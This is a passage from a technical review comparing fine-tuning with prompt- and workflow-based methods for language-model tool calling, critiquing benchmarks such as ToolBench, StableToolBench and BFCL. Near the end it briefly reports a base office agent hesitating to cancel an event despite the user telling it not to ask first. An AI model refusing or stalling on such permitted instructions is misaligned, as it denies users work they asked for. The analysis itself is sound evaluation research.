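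Commercial models are the most common hard case, because their makers have usually already trained them on tool calls. Qin and colleagues' results show how much a workflow can depend on this training. ChatGPT passed many of the ToolBench tests with either ReAct or DFSDT, the search over a tree of calls. Vicuna and Alpaca, two models fine-tuned for general conversation, passed none with either workflow. ChatGPT differed from them in other ways, including size, but its maker had already added support for function calls, so its success with DFSDT was partly due to training.

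He and colleagues use the term "tuning-free" more loosely. They apply it to two baselines, ToolLLaMA and GPT4Tools, that were fine-tuned on tool calls, so it can only mean that they did no further training themselves. ToolLLaMA chose the right tool in 17.73% of their tests, while Llama-3.1-8B without additional training did so in 40.52%. ToolLLaMA's low score is evidence about how a fine-tuned model does on another dataset, but someone who relied on the label would count it against workflows.

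"Tuning-free" means only that the experimenters didn't change the weights of the model that writes the tool calls. The system may still have learned from examples, the model may already have been trained on tools, and the result may not hold on other benchmarks. To judge this, readers need to know what data went into the prompts, the helpers and, as far as its maker discloses it, the model.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

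A comparison between a workflow and fine-tuning should hold constant the base model, the available tools, the prompt format, the overlap between training and test data, and the computing budget. If a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters is compared with a prompted GPT-4, the result mixes the effect of the method with the effects of model size and earlier training. Testing the smaller model both with and without fine-tuning shows how much the fine-tuning added.

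Scores can depend heavily on which tools a model is offered. On the Hugging Face part of APIBench, ToolLLaMA made 88.80% of calls correctly when it was given the right API's documentation, but only 16.77% when Qin and colleagues' retriever had to find it. It is therefore unfair to compare a method that was given the right tools with one that had to search for them.

Differences in format can make a small improvement look large. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on about 800 original examples, before adding their own synthetic data. The share of outputs in a valid format rose from 40.12% to 99.88%, and the score for parameter names rose from 0.08% to 35.67%, but the score for choosing the tool rose only from 29.02% to 31.63%. Llama-3.1-8B already wrote valid output 99.96% of the time, and the same training lowered its score for parameter names from 60.71% to 42.67%. Much of the smaller model's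 improvement therefore probably came from learning the required format, and a clearer prompt or a constraint on the output might also have corrected the format.

Overlap does no harm if researchers report it. Xu, Deng and colleagues label BFCL "in-domain" because it is the source of GenesisFunc's tools. Their model's relative lead of 2.5% to 3.8% over ToolACE-8B on BFCL partly reflects familiarity with those tools. Some overlap is harder to detect. *MetaForge* evaluates partly on WebSight's public training set, because WebSight has no official test set. *MetaForge* did not train on WebSight, but the maker of the base model may have.

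Finally, if a workflow makes more attempts at a task, a fair test lets the baseline make more attempts too. In one experiment, ChatGPT passed 35.3% of ToolBench requests with ReAct and 63.8% with DFSDT, which costs more. Qin and colleagues then repeated ReAct until it had cost as much as DFSDT, and counted a request as passed if any attempt succeeded. This raised ReAct's pass rate to 44.5%, so about a third of DFSDT's advantage came from extra attempts.

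A fair test also gives the fine-tuned model the same workflow as its competitor. In Qin and colleagues' main results, ChatGPT beat ToolLLaMA by 40.2% to 29.0% when both used ReAct, but ToolLLaMA led by 66.7% to 64.8% when both used DFSDT. Testing only one workflow could therefore have favoured either model.

### A very small model that beat ChatGPT

In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 2022 Meta model with 350 million weights, on 187,542 examples from ToolBench. It passed 77.55% of ToolBench's 1,100 test requests, compared with 26.00% for ChatGPT with chain-of-thought. They conclude that targeted training can make a small model much better at tool calls than large general-purpose ones.

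The test comes from the same source as the training data, which favours the fine-tuned model. The model did about as well on requests involving tools or categories that ToolBench sets aside as new as it did on the rest, scoring between 74.0% and 80.5% in all six groups. This could be a sign of good generalisation, but Jhandi and colleagues describe no check that the supposedly new tools were absent from their training examples, and they tested no other dataset. They also give no score for OPT-350M before training, so the gain from training is unknown.

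The judge is a bigger problem. In ToolBench's original scoring, according to *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a language model first decides whether a task is solvable, and a task judged unsolvable counts as a pass whatever the answer. In one run of ChatGPT with chain-of-thought on 200 requests, the judge called 23 tasks unsolvable and found that only 19 answers solved the task, yet the pass rate was 33.0%. In a run with DFSDT on the same 200 requests, it called 68 tasks unsolvable and found 17 solutions, and the pass rate was 50.5%.

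People who checked samples of this judge's decisions found it was right about whether a task was solvable 65% of the time and about whether an answer solved it 68% of the time. Both figures are well below the 87.1% agreement on pass rate that Qin and colleagues reported, although the samples contained only 50 to 100 questions each. Jhandi and colleagues used the same family of judge and don't report how many of their model's passes were for tasks the judge labelled unsolvable.

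The baseline figures also need explaining. The next table gives pass rates on one group of 200 requests, which contain new instructions for a single familiar tool. "Single path" means ReAct, which the two later papers call chain-of-thought.

| System | Qin and colleagues | Guo, Cheng and colleagues' rerun | Jhandi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single path | 41.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
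| ChatGPT, DFSDT | 54.5% | 53.2% | Not included |
| ToolLLaMA, single path | 25.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 57.0% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| Fine-tuned OPT-350M | | | 78.5% |

Jhandi and colleagues' baselines are close to the rerun's. By the time of the rerun, many of ToolBench's APIs had changed or disappeared, and only 44.4% of calls to them succeeded. Their baselines may therefore be low partly because the tools no longer worked. Their comparison also omits the stronger way of running ChatGPT.

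Jhandi and colleagues state that all models faced the same conditions. But they also write that the judge assessed solutions "without requiring live API execution", and they don't explain where the tools' results came from. If the baselines ran into broken APIs and the small model didn't, the comparison was unfair. If no model received real results, the judge could assess only whether a solution looked right, and training on ToolBench's solutions is good practice for writing solutions that look right.

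They attribute the baselines' low scores to training on general-purpose data. The best reason to doubt this is ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that Qin and colleagues fine-tuned on ToolBench itself. If targeted training explained the result, ToolLLaMA should have benefited too, yet it scored 30.18% with DFSDT.

Jhandi and colleagues report a maximum input of 8,192 tokens for every model, but Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives a default maximum of 2,048 for OPT models. It is unclear how they reconciled the two, since they don't mention extending the limit. Qin and colleagues had to extend LLaMA-2's limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens because API responses can be so long.

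The paper acknowledges that its model may not work with other tools, because its training data is so closely tied to the test. Given the problems with the judge and baselines, the 77.55% result isn't good evidence of skill even on ToolBench.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues' repaired benchmark shows how much such details can matter. It keeps the 765 requests that three stronger models rated solvable by vote, simulates APIs that no longer work, and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. DFSDT still helped, raising ChatGPT's score from 46.6% to 63.0%. But the fine-tuned ToolLLaMA no longer matched ChatGPT when both used DFSDT, scoring only 46.6%.

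### A fine-tuned model for business workflows

Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, make a more modest claim with better controls. At the software company ServiceNow, they compared how well models write "low-code workflows", or automated business routines. One example finds all incidents assigned to an inactive user and reassigns them to that user's manager. The model has to choose steps that exist in the customer's system, put them in order and fill in their inputs, so the task closely resembles planning a series of tool calls.

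They fine-tuned Mistral-Nemo-12B and prompted several larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The fine-tuned model beat the best prompted ones by 7.2 points on 108 requests from expert users and by 12.4 points on 1,072 workflows from ten customers' systems. The main reported result, a 10% average improvement in quality, is the average of these two gaps. The score measures how closely a workflow matches a single reference answer, and it correlated well with experts' ratings (0.78) on 30 examples.

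All models received suggested steps and data from the same retriever and built the workflow in the same stages. The researchers also tested a version of Mistral-Nemo-12B that had general instruction training but no training on workflows, and it did poorly. The fine-tuned model started from the version without instruction training, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is close enough to suggest that the workflow examples made a large difference.

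The retriever was fine-tuned, so the prompted systems weren't free of training either. Its mistakes also affected them more than the fine-tuned model. When the researchers gave both models every step that the correct outline needed, GPT-4o's score for outlines of the expert users' workflows rose from 70.5 to 74.7 and the fine-tuned model's from 77.5 to 78.8, which cut the fine-tuned model's lead from 7.0 points to 4.1. The fine-tuned model may have remembered common steps that the retriever missed, which helps on this platform but wouldn't on another.

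The two sides also had different amounts of information about the task. The fine-tuned model was trained on 2,278 workflows, while the others relied on long handwritten prompts with guidelines and some examples. Part of the fine-tuned model's advantage may come from having learned the labellers' conventions. It did especially well on requests that left steps implicit, which the labelling instructions had covered, scoring 65.1 compared with 58.5 for GPT-4o. It did worse than Gemini on workflows with loops, parallel branches or error handling, which depend less on ServiceNow's own conventions, scoring 63.8 compared with 70.0.

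The customers' systems are a fairly demanding test of generalisation. They come from industries such as retail and banking, and their steps and tables have different names from those in the training data. The fine-tuned model's lead was larger on these systems than on the expert users' requests. But the platform and output format stayed the same, so the result supports fine-tuning for new customers of a familiar product but not for tools in general.

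The prompted models also weren't run in an agent workflow that checked and revised their answers. On the expert users' requests, 17.3% of the workflows GPT-4o generated had an obvious structural error, such as an ELSE step without an IF. A simple program could detect many of these errors and prompt the model to try again, but the study didn't test that. It compares fine-tuning with a good prompt, using models that were well behind the best by December 2026.

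## Prompts and workflows learned without changing the model

The prompted models in the ServiceNow study relied on handwritten prompts, but a system can also learn what to put in the prompt through practice, without changing the model. It runs the model on sample tasks, identifies what went right and wrong, and adds the lesson to the prompt for later tasks.

Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, describe many such methods as one loop:

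Cₜ₊₁ = f(Cₜ, g(τₜ, rₜ, Cₜ))

C is the text the model reads with every task, such as a prompt or a list of lessons. τ is the trajectory of a practice task, and r is its score. A reflecting model g diagnoses what went wrong, and an editing model f changes C accordingly. Reflexion uses a similar process to retry the same task, but here the lessons are meant for new tasks.

Suppose a model calls `convert_currency(amount=1, from="XAU", to="CNY")` in one practice attempt and fails, then calls `metal_price` first in another and succeeds. The lesson could be "get a metal's dollar price before converting it", or "check that a tool accepts the kind of value you are passing". The first lesson is precise but useless without a similar pair of tools. The second could help with any tool but may be too vague to change what the model does.

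### Training-Free GRPO, step by step

*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, is a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of five attempts are right, each right one gets a value of 1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive values more likely.

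Yuzheng Cai, Siqi Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, keep the group of attempts but replace the number with a written comparison. Their method, developed at Tencent, works as follows on mathematics problems:

1. The model attempts each practice problem five times, with the current list of lessons in its prompt. The list starts empty.
2. A program scores the attempts against the correct answer. It goes on only with problems that have both right and wrong attempts, since otherwise there is nothing to compare.
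3. The same model summarises each attempt step by step, knowing the correct answer and whether the attempt reached it.
4. The model compares the summaries, explains why some attempts succeeded, and proposes lessons to add, change or delete.
5. At the end of the batch, the model merges the proposals into a new list. Each lesson can have at most 32 words and should describe a strategy, not a particular calculation.

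Three passes over 100 problems produced 48 lessons and cost about $18. One lesson is to check a geometric solution against all the conditions in the problem. On a test problem about two rectangles, the model without the lessons drew one rectangle on the wrong side of a line and gave a length of about 106.9. With the lessons, it found the correct length, 104.

The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 2025 model with 671 billion weights, running ReAct with a code interpreter. The lessons raised its average score over 32 runs from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. These gains are small, since each competition has 30 problems and the model solved on average fewer than two more problems per run.

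Lessons that the model wrote without any practice didn't help (79.8% and 67.3%). Learning from one attempt per problem gave 80.4% and 69.3%, and learning without the correct answers gave 80.7% and 68.9%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on comparing several attempts at each problem and on having the correct answers, so the method needs much the same supervision as training.

### The drop to 18.3%

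Cai and colleagues argue that their method generalises better than training because training narrows a model's abilities. Their main evidence is that ReTool, a model another team trained with RL to solve mathematics problems with code, scored only 18.3% on WebWalkerQA, a test of web search. The next table combines their comparison across domains with the untrained baselines from their other experiments.

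| System | Underlying model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| ReTool, trained on mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B | 67.0 | 49.3 | 18.3 |
| ReAct | Qwen3-32B | 29.1 | 19.5 | Not reported |
| MiroThinker, trained on web search | Qwen3-32B | 43.5 | 36.8 | 53.6 |
| ReAct | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 80.0 | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| Training-Free GRPO | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 82.7 | 73.3 | 67.8 |

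The first two rows share a base model, so the fall from 31.9% to 18.3% is good evidence that this training harmed web search. MiroThinker's results suggest that such harm isn't inevitable. It was trained on web tasks, yet scored 14 to 17 points higher on mathematics than untrained Qwen3-32B. The comparison is rough because the untrained model had thinking turned off, while MiroThinker may have had it on.

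The last row can't show that written lessons generalise better, because its model is about 20 times as large and already scored 63.2% on web search without any lessons. The system also learned separate lessons for each domain, from 100 mathematics problems and 100 web queries. Cai and colleagues report no test of the mathematics lessons on web search, which would give the result to compare with ReTool's 18.3%.

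A developer can swap one list of lessons for another without changing the model. LoRA offers much the same option, since a developer can keep the added weights separate and load them only for mathematics. Both methods need a way to recognise which domain a request belongs to.

Training also improved the smaller models far more than lessons did in the practised domain. ReTool gained 37 and 26 points on the two competitions, while lessons added 4.4 and 5.9 for Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size. Lessons lowered the web search accuracy of QwQ-32B, another model of that size, from 27.5% to 25.5%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method needs a more capable model, but the drop amounts to one of the test's 51 questions.

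### Reflective prompt evolution

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts instead of a single list of lessons. At each step, the program runs one candidate on a few training tasks. A model then reads the trajectories and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and rewrites the prompt for one part of the system. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, the program tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

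The program favours building on prompts that score highest on at least some individual validation tasks, because a prompt with a mediocre average may contain a strategy the others lack. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score across four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the current best prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained the same Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The average score over six benchmarks was 45.2 with neither method, 48.9 with GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 practice attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on AIME 2025 (38.0 compared with 32.0). On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, GRPO raised the score only from 42.3 to 43.3, compared with 62.3 for GEPA, so better training settings might have narrowed the gap.

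This is strong evidence that a frozen model can learn from few attempts. It is weaker evidence about generalisation, since the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the practice questions, and it is no evidence about SFT. The only real transfer test moved the prompts to another model, which can't be done with fine-tuned weights when the models are unrelated. Prompts learned with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, about three quarters of the gain from prompts learned with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

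### Learning the plan but not the tools

Unlike the previous two studies, *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the tools after learning. Its system, FlowScout, learns a whole workflow and represents it as a graph. Some nodes query a language model and others call a tool, while the connections determine which node runs next and which results it receives.

FlowScout extracts the most common pattern of calls from records of successful tool use. It then removes the tools' names, so that "call `metal_price`, then `convert_currency`" becomes "call a tool, then pass its result to another". Next, it tries up to 30 revisions, in which GPT-4o examines where the current workflow failed and adds steps, branches or retries, or rewrites a prompt. The version with the best validation score becomes the final workflow, which GPT-4o mini runs.

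Hao and colleagues score the result in two ways. *Tool invocation correctness* compares the calls made with a reference list:

TC = (matching calls in the right order) / (the larger of the number of reference calls and calls made)

A call matches if it uses the same tool and arguments as a call in the reference. If the reference has two calls and the workflow makes both plus an unnecessary third, TC is 2/3. The *execution score* (ES) measures the quality of the final answer. A judge model compares the answer with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 1 on each of correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. ES is the average of these four scores.

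The test of new tools used 682 finance tools from ToolBench, split into two halves so that each tool had a counterpart in the other half that did a similar job. FlowScout built its workflow with one half and ran it with the other. AFlow, a rival workflow generator, has no TC score because its workflows make no real tool calls.

| Measure | Tools | ReAct | AFlow | FlowScout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
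| TC | Familiar | 0.512 | None | 0.658 |
| TC | New | 0.457 | None | 0.566 |
| ES | Familiar | 0.611 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| ES | New | 0.605 | 0.587 | 0.675 |

FlowScout had the best scores on the new tools, where it kept 85.98% of its TC and 91.86% of its ES. But ReAct, which had learned nothing from the familiar tools, kept 89% and 99%. If FlowScout had lost only as much as ReAct did, its ES would have been 0.727. Some of what FlowScout learned was therefore specific to the familiar tools. About 74% of its lead over ReAct in TC and 57% of its lead in ES carried over to the new ones.

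Hao and colleagues attribute this transfer to separating the plan from the choice of tool. One of their travel workflows splits a request into parts, calls tools for each part, checks whether anything is missing and, if so, calls another tool. When a user asked for the distance between two cities and a hotel in one of them, the check showed that the hotel was missing. None of these steps depends on a tool's name. The model reads the tool schemas at run time and picks whichever tool suits the step, so the plan can stay the same when the tools change.

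The explanation is plausible, but Hao and colleagues didn't test a version with fixed tools to confirm it. The pairing also made the swap easier than it might be in practice. A plan with one call for a currency conversion could fail if the new provider required two, one to look up a code and another to convert. The test covers only finance. FlowScout also took longer than ReAct, averaging 22.8 seconds per request across the study's four domains compared with 11.4.

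The opposite approach is to learn which tools to use. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measure how much less likely a model's own answer becomes when they remove a tool's output from the history. The tools whose removal lowers the likelihood most stay on a short list for that type of task. As the full catalogue grew from 30 to 240 tools, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 34.5% when it saw every tool but stayed at 53.8% or above with the short list. The method cannot rate a tool that has never run, so it suits a large catalogue better than one that changes often.

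### Better descriptions for new tools

Even with a good plan, the model has to understand a new tool from its description, and many descriptions are poor. EasyTool prompts a language model to rewrite these descriptions, one tool at a time. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trace-Free+, a method that instead trains a model to do the rewriting, in the hope that it learns what good descriptions have in common.

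The model that writes the descriptions is Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on improved descriptions of 991 tools. Early in training, most examples include a summary of what happened when an agent used the tool, such as which formats caused errors. Fewer and fewer later examples include this summary, so the model has to produce the same description from the original schema alone. After training, it can improve a new tool's description before anyone has called the tool.

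The original description for a service that rates a location's walkability was just "Get Walk Score". The writer added that latitude must be between −90 and 90 and that the tool is unsuitable for live traffic data. The writer can also invent restrictions that the server doesn't have, and Guo, Dong and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

They tested the descriptions with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The table shows the percentage of requests in which every step succeeded. "Guidelines" means that a language model rewrote each description following general advice, without fine-tuning. None of the test tools was in the writer's training data, and RestBench is another team's dataset.

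| Descriptions | StableToolBench, several steps | StableToolBench, one step | RestBench, films | RestBench, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5 | 59.2 | 49.5 | 34.9 |
| Guidelines | 41.5 | 61.6 | 58.0 | 45.7 |
| Trace-Free+ | 44.6 | 60.7 | 74.9 | 49.3 |

General advice accounted for most of the improvement on StableToolBench and for the music service. Training the writer made a large difference only for films. EasyTool helped on RestBench, with 52.5% for films and 43.2% for music, but did worse than the original descriptions on StableToolBench. Guo, Dong and colleagues suggest that its prompts suited older models such as ChatGPT and work less well with newer ones.

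The new descriptions also help an agent that has itself been fine-tuned. Another experiment used Qwen3-4B as the agent, with and without SFT on the same 991 tools.

| Agent | Descriptions | StableToolBench | RestBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Original | 37.4 | 54.1 |
| Base model | Trace-Free+ | 40.1 | 62.1 |
| Fine-tuned | Original | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| Fine-tuned | Trace-Free+ | 41.8 | 62.9 |

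Some of the percentage gains printed in the paper don't match the scores beside them, and the scores are more reliable. On StableToolBench, better descriptions added 2.7 points for the base model and 1.8 for the fine-tuned one, so the gains from the two methods overlap a little. On RestBench, better descriptions added about 8 points for both agents, while fine-tuning the agent added only about 1.

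Both methods used supervised training on the same tools, so the frozen agent's advantage on RestBench comes from what the training taught, not from avoiding training. A description writer learns to state which values a tool accepts and when to use it, which is useful for almost any tool. The evidence comes from one small model on two datasets, but it suggests that training data is sometimes better used to improve the schemas than to improve the agent that reads them.

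### How learned text overfits

A learned prompt can memorise its training examples, much as model weights can. GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA contains sensible general advice, such as searching for what the first document left out. It also contains a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which would help little with an unrelated task such as customer service. *TextReg* (2026) describes how each revision adds another narrow rule, the prompt gets longer, and accuracy falls on tasks unlike the training ones.

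Choosing the prompt with the highest test score can exaggerate how good that prompt is. Suppose that 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 60% and a developer tests each on 50 tasks. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 73% on average, and its lead would disappear on new tasks. Testing all the prompts on the same tasks reduces this effect, but *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) identifies small samples as the setting where overfitting is most likely.

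A separate validation set catches some of these mistakes. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), three changes to a prompt for command-line tasks looked promising on the training tasks but lowered the validation score by 3 points, so the system went back to an earlier version. However, if the validation tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, they can't reveal that a prompt suits only that source, as was the case with Ta and colleagues' reviewer prompts.

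Vassilyev and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of harm. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the lessons for two smaller models, using GEPA and ACE. ACE keeps lessons as separate entries and edits them one at a time. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 Nano on held-out tasks.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 81.5 | 76.2 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge tasks | 75.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 |
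| BrowseComp+, web research | 40.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| RewardBench2, ranking answers | 67.2 | 76.5 | 62.7 |

GEPA's loss on the 417 challenge tasks is about 38 tasks, too many to dismiss as chance. Vassilyev and colleagues attribute ACE's loss on RewardBench2 to step-by-step rules that interfered with a simple judgement. When they ran each practice task several times and let the reflecting model compare a success with a failure, as in Training-Free GRPO, the score rose from 62.7 to 77.8. A single failure can mislead because it may be a fluke, and the next edit may then undo the lesson drawn from it or overwrite an older one that worked.

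How well learned text works can also depend on the model using it. GEPA's prompts transferred well from Qwen3-8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, but *APO-DD* (2026) found that some prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B did worse on Gemma-4-12B than the untuned prompt they started from. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that gains often fail to transfer to other models or benchmarks.

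The choice of practice tasks also seems to matter. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026), prompts learned on complicated game tasks carried over best to other tasks in the same game, because they covered skills that every task needed, such as recovering from a wrong turn. Prompts learned on a task about opening things carried over poorly. A developer who expects new tools could have the model practise on varied tasks with several steps, and hold back some tools to test the lessons on. A person can also read the lessons and delete individual lines, which isn't possible with weights.

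## Fine-tuned models on unseen tools and other datasets

In tests on tools and datasets left out of training, fine-tuning has mostly helped models that were poor at tool calls to begin with. Newer models have often done slightly worse after fine-tuning, even when they improved a great deal on their training data.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Laskar and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind. They trained each of six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on xLAM, ToolACE, Glaive, or a mixture with up to 20,000 examples from each. They compared three methods: SFT with LoRA, GRPO, and SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. They then tested each model on 1,000 held-out examples from every dataset, counting an example as correct only if the model reproduced all the reference calls. They used the same prompt and call format throughout, so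 no model failed just because a format was new.

SFT did better than GRPO on familiar data, even though GRPO's rewards came from the same scoring function that later graded the tests. SFT beat the base model in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, and it was the best of the three methods in 15. The smallest model gained the most, rising from 66.0% to 85.6% on xLAM.

The ranking of methods changes when the test data come from a different dataset. Laskar and colleagues list 54 settings in which the training and test datasets differ, and GRPO was the best method in 29 of them. But 18 of the 54 use the mixture, which contains training examples from the same source as the test. In the other 36, where the source is new, GRPO was best in 25 and SFT in 8.

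The next table compares each method with the base model in those 36 settings to show whether training improved performance. The base model averaged 47.9%.

| Method | Better than base model | Equal | Worse | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11 | 1 | 24 | 45.9% |
| GRPO | 26 | 4 | 6 | 47.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9 | 0 | 27 | 44.2% |

Many of the 36 differences are only a point or two, which could easily be chance with 1,000 examples per test. Averages over the six models show where the larger differences come from.

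| Trained on | Tested on | Base model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | xLAM | 73.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 |
| xLAM | ToolACE | 26.0 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| xLAM | Glaive | 44.1 | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| ToolACE | ToolACE | 26.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| ToolACE | xLAM | 73.7 | 75.3 | 62.6 |
| ToolACE | Glaive | 44.1 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| Glaive | Glaive | 44.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| Glaive | xLAM | 73.7 | 64.8 | 76.5 |
| Glaive | ToolACE | 26.0 | 23.2 | 28.0 |

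After SFT on xLAM or ToolACE, accuracy on the other sources hardly changed. SFT on Glaive lowered accuracy, mainly in small models. On xLAM's test, the two smallest models lost 20.5 and 24.6 points, the 4B model lost 8.2, and the 8B and 14B models lost about one point each, while the 32B model gained 2.2. Laskar and colleagues attribute the losses to Glaive's narrow format, which never includes the parallel calls that xLAM often needs. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO on the same examples raised the average on xLAM.

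GRPO helped slightly in most cases but occasionally failed badly. Three of the models it trained on ToolACE did very badly on xLAM, and the 4B model fell from 76.6% to 41.4%. Without these three cases, GRPO's average would be 1.6 points above the base model's. The same three models had also barely improved or got worse on ToolACE's own test, so something probably went wrong in training. GRPO also needs much more computation per example than SFT.

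SFT on the mixture beat the base model in 17 of 18 settings and came within about five points of the specialised models. This suggests that a developer who can collect examples from several likely sources should train on all of them. It isn't evidence of transfer, because each test source was also in the training data.

### Base models with less tool training gain more

Results look very different for Qwen2.5, the previous generation of the same family. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on four public datasets and tested it on five other benchmarks: ToolAlpaca, Seal-Tools, Nexus Raven, API-Bank and SNIPS.

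| Training data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.9 |
| xLAM | 60,000 | 43.6 |
| Hammer | 210,000 | 43.7 |
| ToolACE | 12,000 | 44.7 |
| ToolRL | 4,000 | 46.1 |

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on any of the four datasets raised its score on every benchmark. Two of those datasets, xLAM and ToolACE, gave Qwen3 models almost no benefit on other sources. The two studies used different tests, but the most obvious explanation for the different results is that Qwen2.5-1.5B was so poor at tool calls before fine-tuning that almost any training helped.

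*Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) also uses Qwen2.5. The dataset covers 3,571 web APIs from 40 countries, kept only after weekly checks that they still responded, with requests in 29 languages. Zhang and Zhu fine-tuned four models with 3 or 7 billion weights on 15,790 tasks and tested them on Nexus Raven, Seal-Tools and ToolAlpaca. All the scores rose, by 2.1 to 25.8 points for choosing the right tool and by 2.8 to 20.0 points for writing the whole call.

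The average gain in writing calls was about 11 points on these outside benchmarks, roughly a quarter of the 46-point gain on the dataset's own test. That test also contains many APIs that were absent from training. Part of the larger gain probably comes from learning the dataset's output format, which includes a written line of reasoning. The outside scores also measure only precision, the share of a model's output that is correct. A model can raise its precision by leaving out calls it is unsure about.

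In He and colleagues' tests, two fine-tuned models from 2023, GPT4Tools and ToolLLaMA, chose the right tool 22.3% and 17.7% of the time. Four newer models without extra training scored between 24.2% and 45.3%. This comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the age of the underlying models. In a cleaner comparison from the same study, fine-tuning on about 800 requests raised Llama-3.1-8B from 40.5% to 48.1% but lowered Mistral-7B from 45.3% to 18.3%.

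In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych trained four small models on the same data. The BFCL average they report combines curated single-turn requests, requests from real users, multi-turn conversations and irrelevance detection. After training, it rose from 35.9 to 46.8 for Falcon3-3B, but fell from 63.4 to 48.6 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 68.7 to 65.7 for Qwen3-4B. The fourth model, Phi-4-mini, went from 0% to 74.5% on the curated requests. About a third of that gain came from formatting, because the base model would have scored 24.7% if the scorer had accepted calls written as ordinary code.

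Qwen3-1.7B is the smallest of the four, so size doesn't explain why it lost the most. It got 84.2% of the curated requests right before training and lost only about 4 points there. Most of the loss was in irrelevance detection, which fell from 81.2% to 35.4%. A model that already calls tools well has less to learn from new examples, and training on them can weaken its existing ability to recognise when not to call a tool.

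### An office assistant in an online shop

Kovalenko and Redchych's main experiment tests a change of domain. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. A program replays the agent's calls, then checks the final state and whether the agent asked before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. They trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA on about 6,000 correct office trajectories and 15,000 public examples of tool use.

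| Test | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of office task | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Office tasks with six distractor tools | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| – familiar kinds only | 46.3% | 99.3% |
| – new kinds only | 57.3% | 59.7% |
| Online shop | 74.4% | 82.6% |

Nearly all of the rise from 52% to 81% comes from nine of the 17 kinds of task in the test, which also occur in training, although the paper presents it as a result on unseen kinds of task with distractor tools. The distractors didn't confuse the trained model, but it improved by only 2.4 points on the eight new kinds of task.

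That small average combines large changes in both directions. When a user wanted to cancel an event and told the agent not to ask first, success rose from 32% to 100%, because the base model had often hesitated despite the instruction. Success fell from 75% to 19% when a user wanted to answer an email from someone who had never written, and the trained model often wrote a reply anyway. Neither version asked which of two people with the same first name the user meant.

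The shop is a better test of transfer because it has a separate set of tools for finding products, editing a cart, placing orders and issuing refunds. Success rose by 8.2 points, and the model wrote about a third as much text per task. The 15,000 public examples may have included some shopping tools, so the domain may not have been entirely new to the model. The three weaker models gained more, between 26 and 41 points, but none exceeded 54%.

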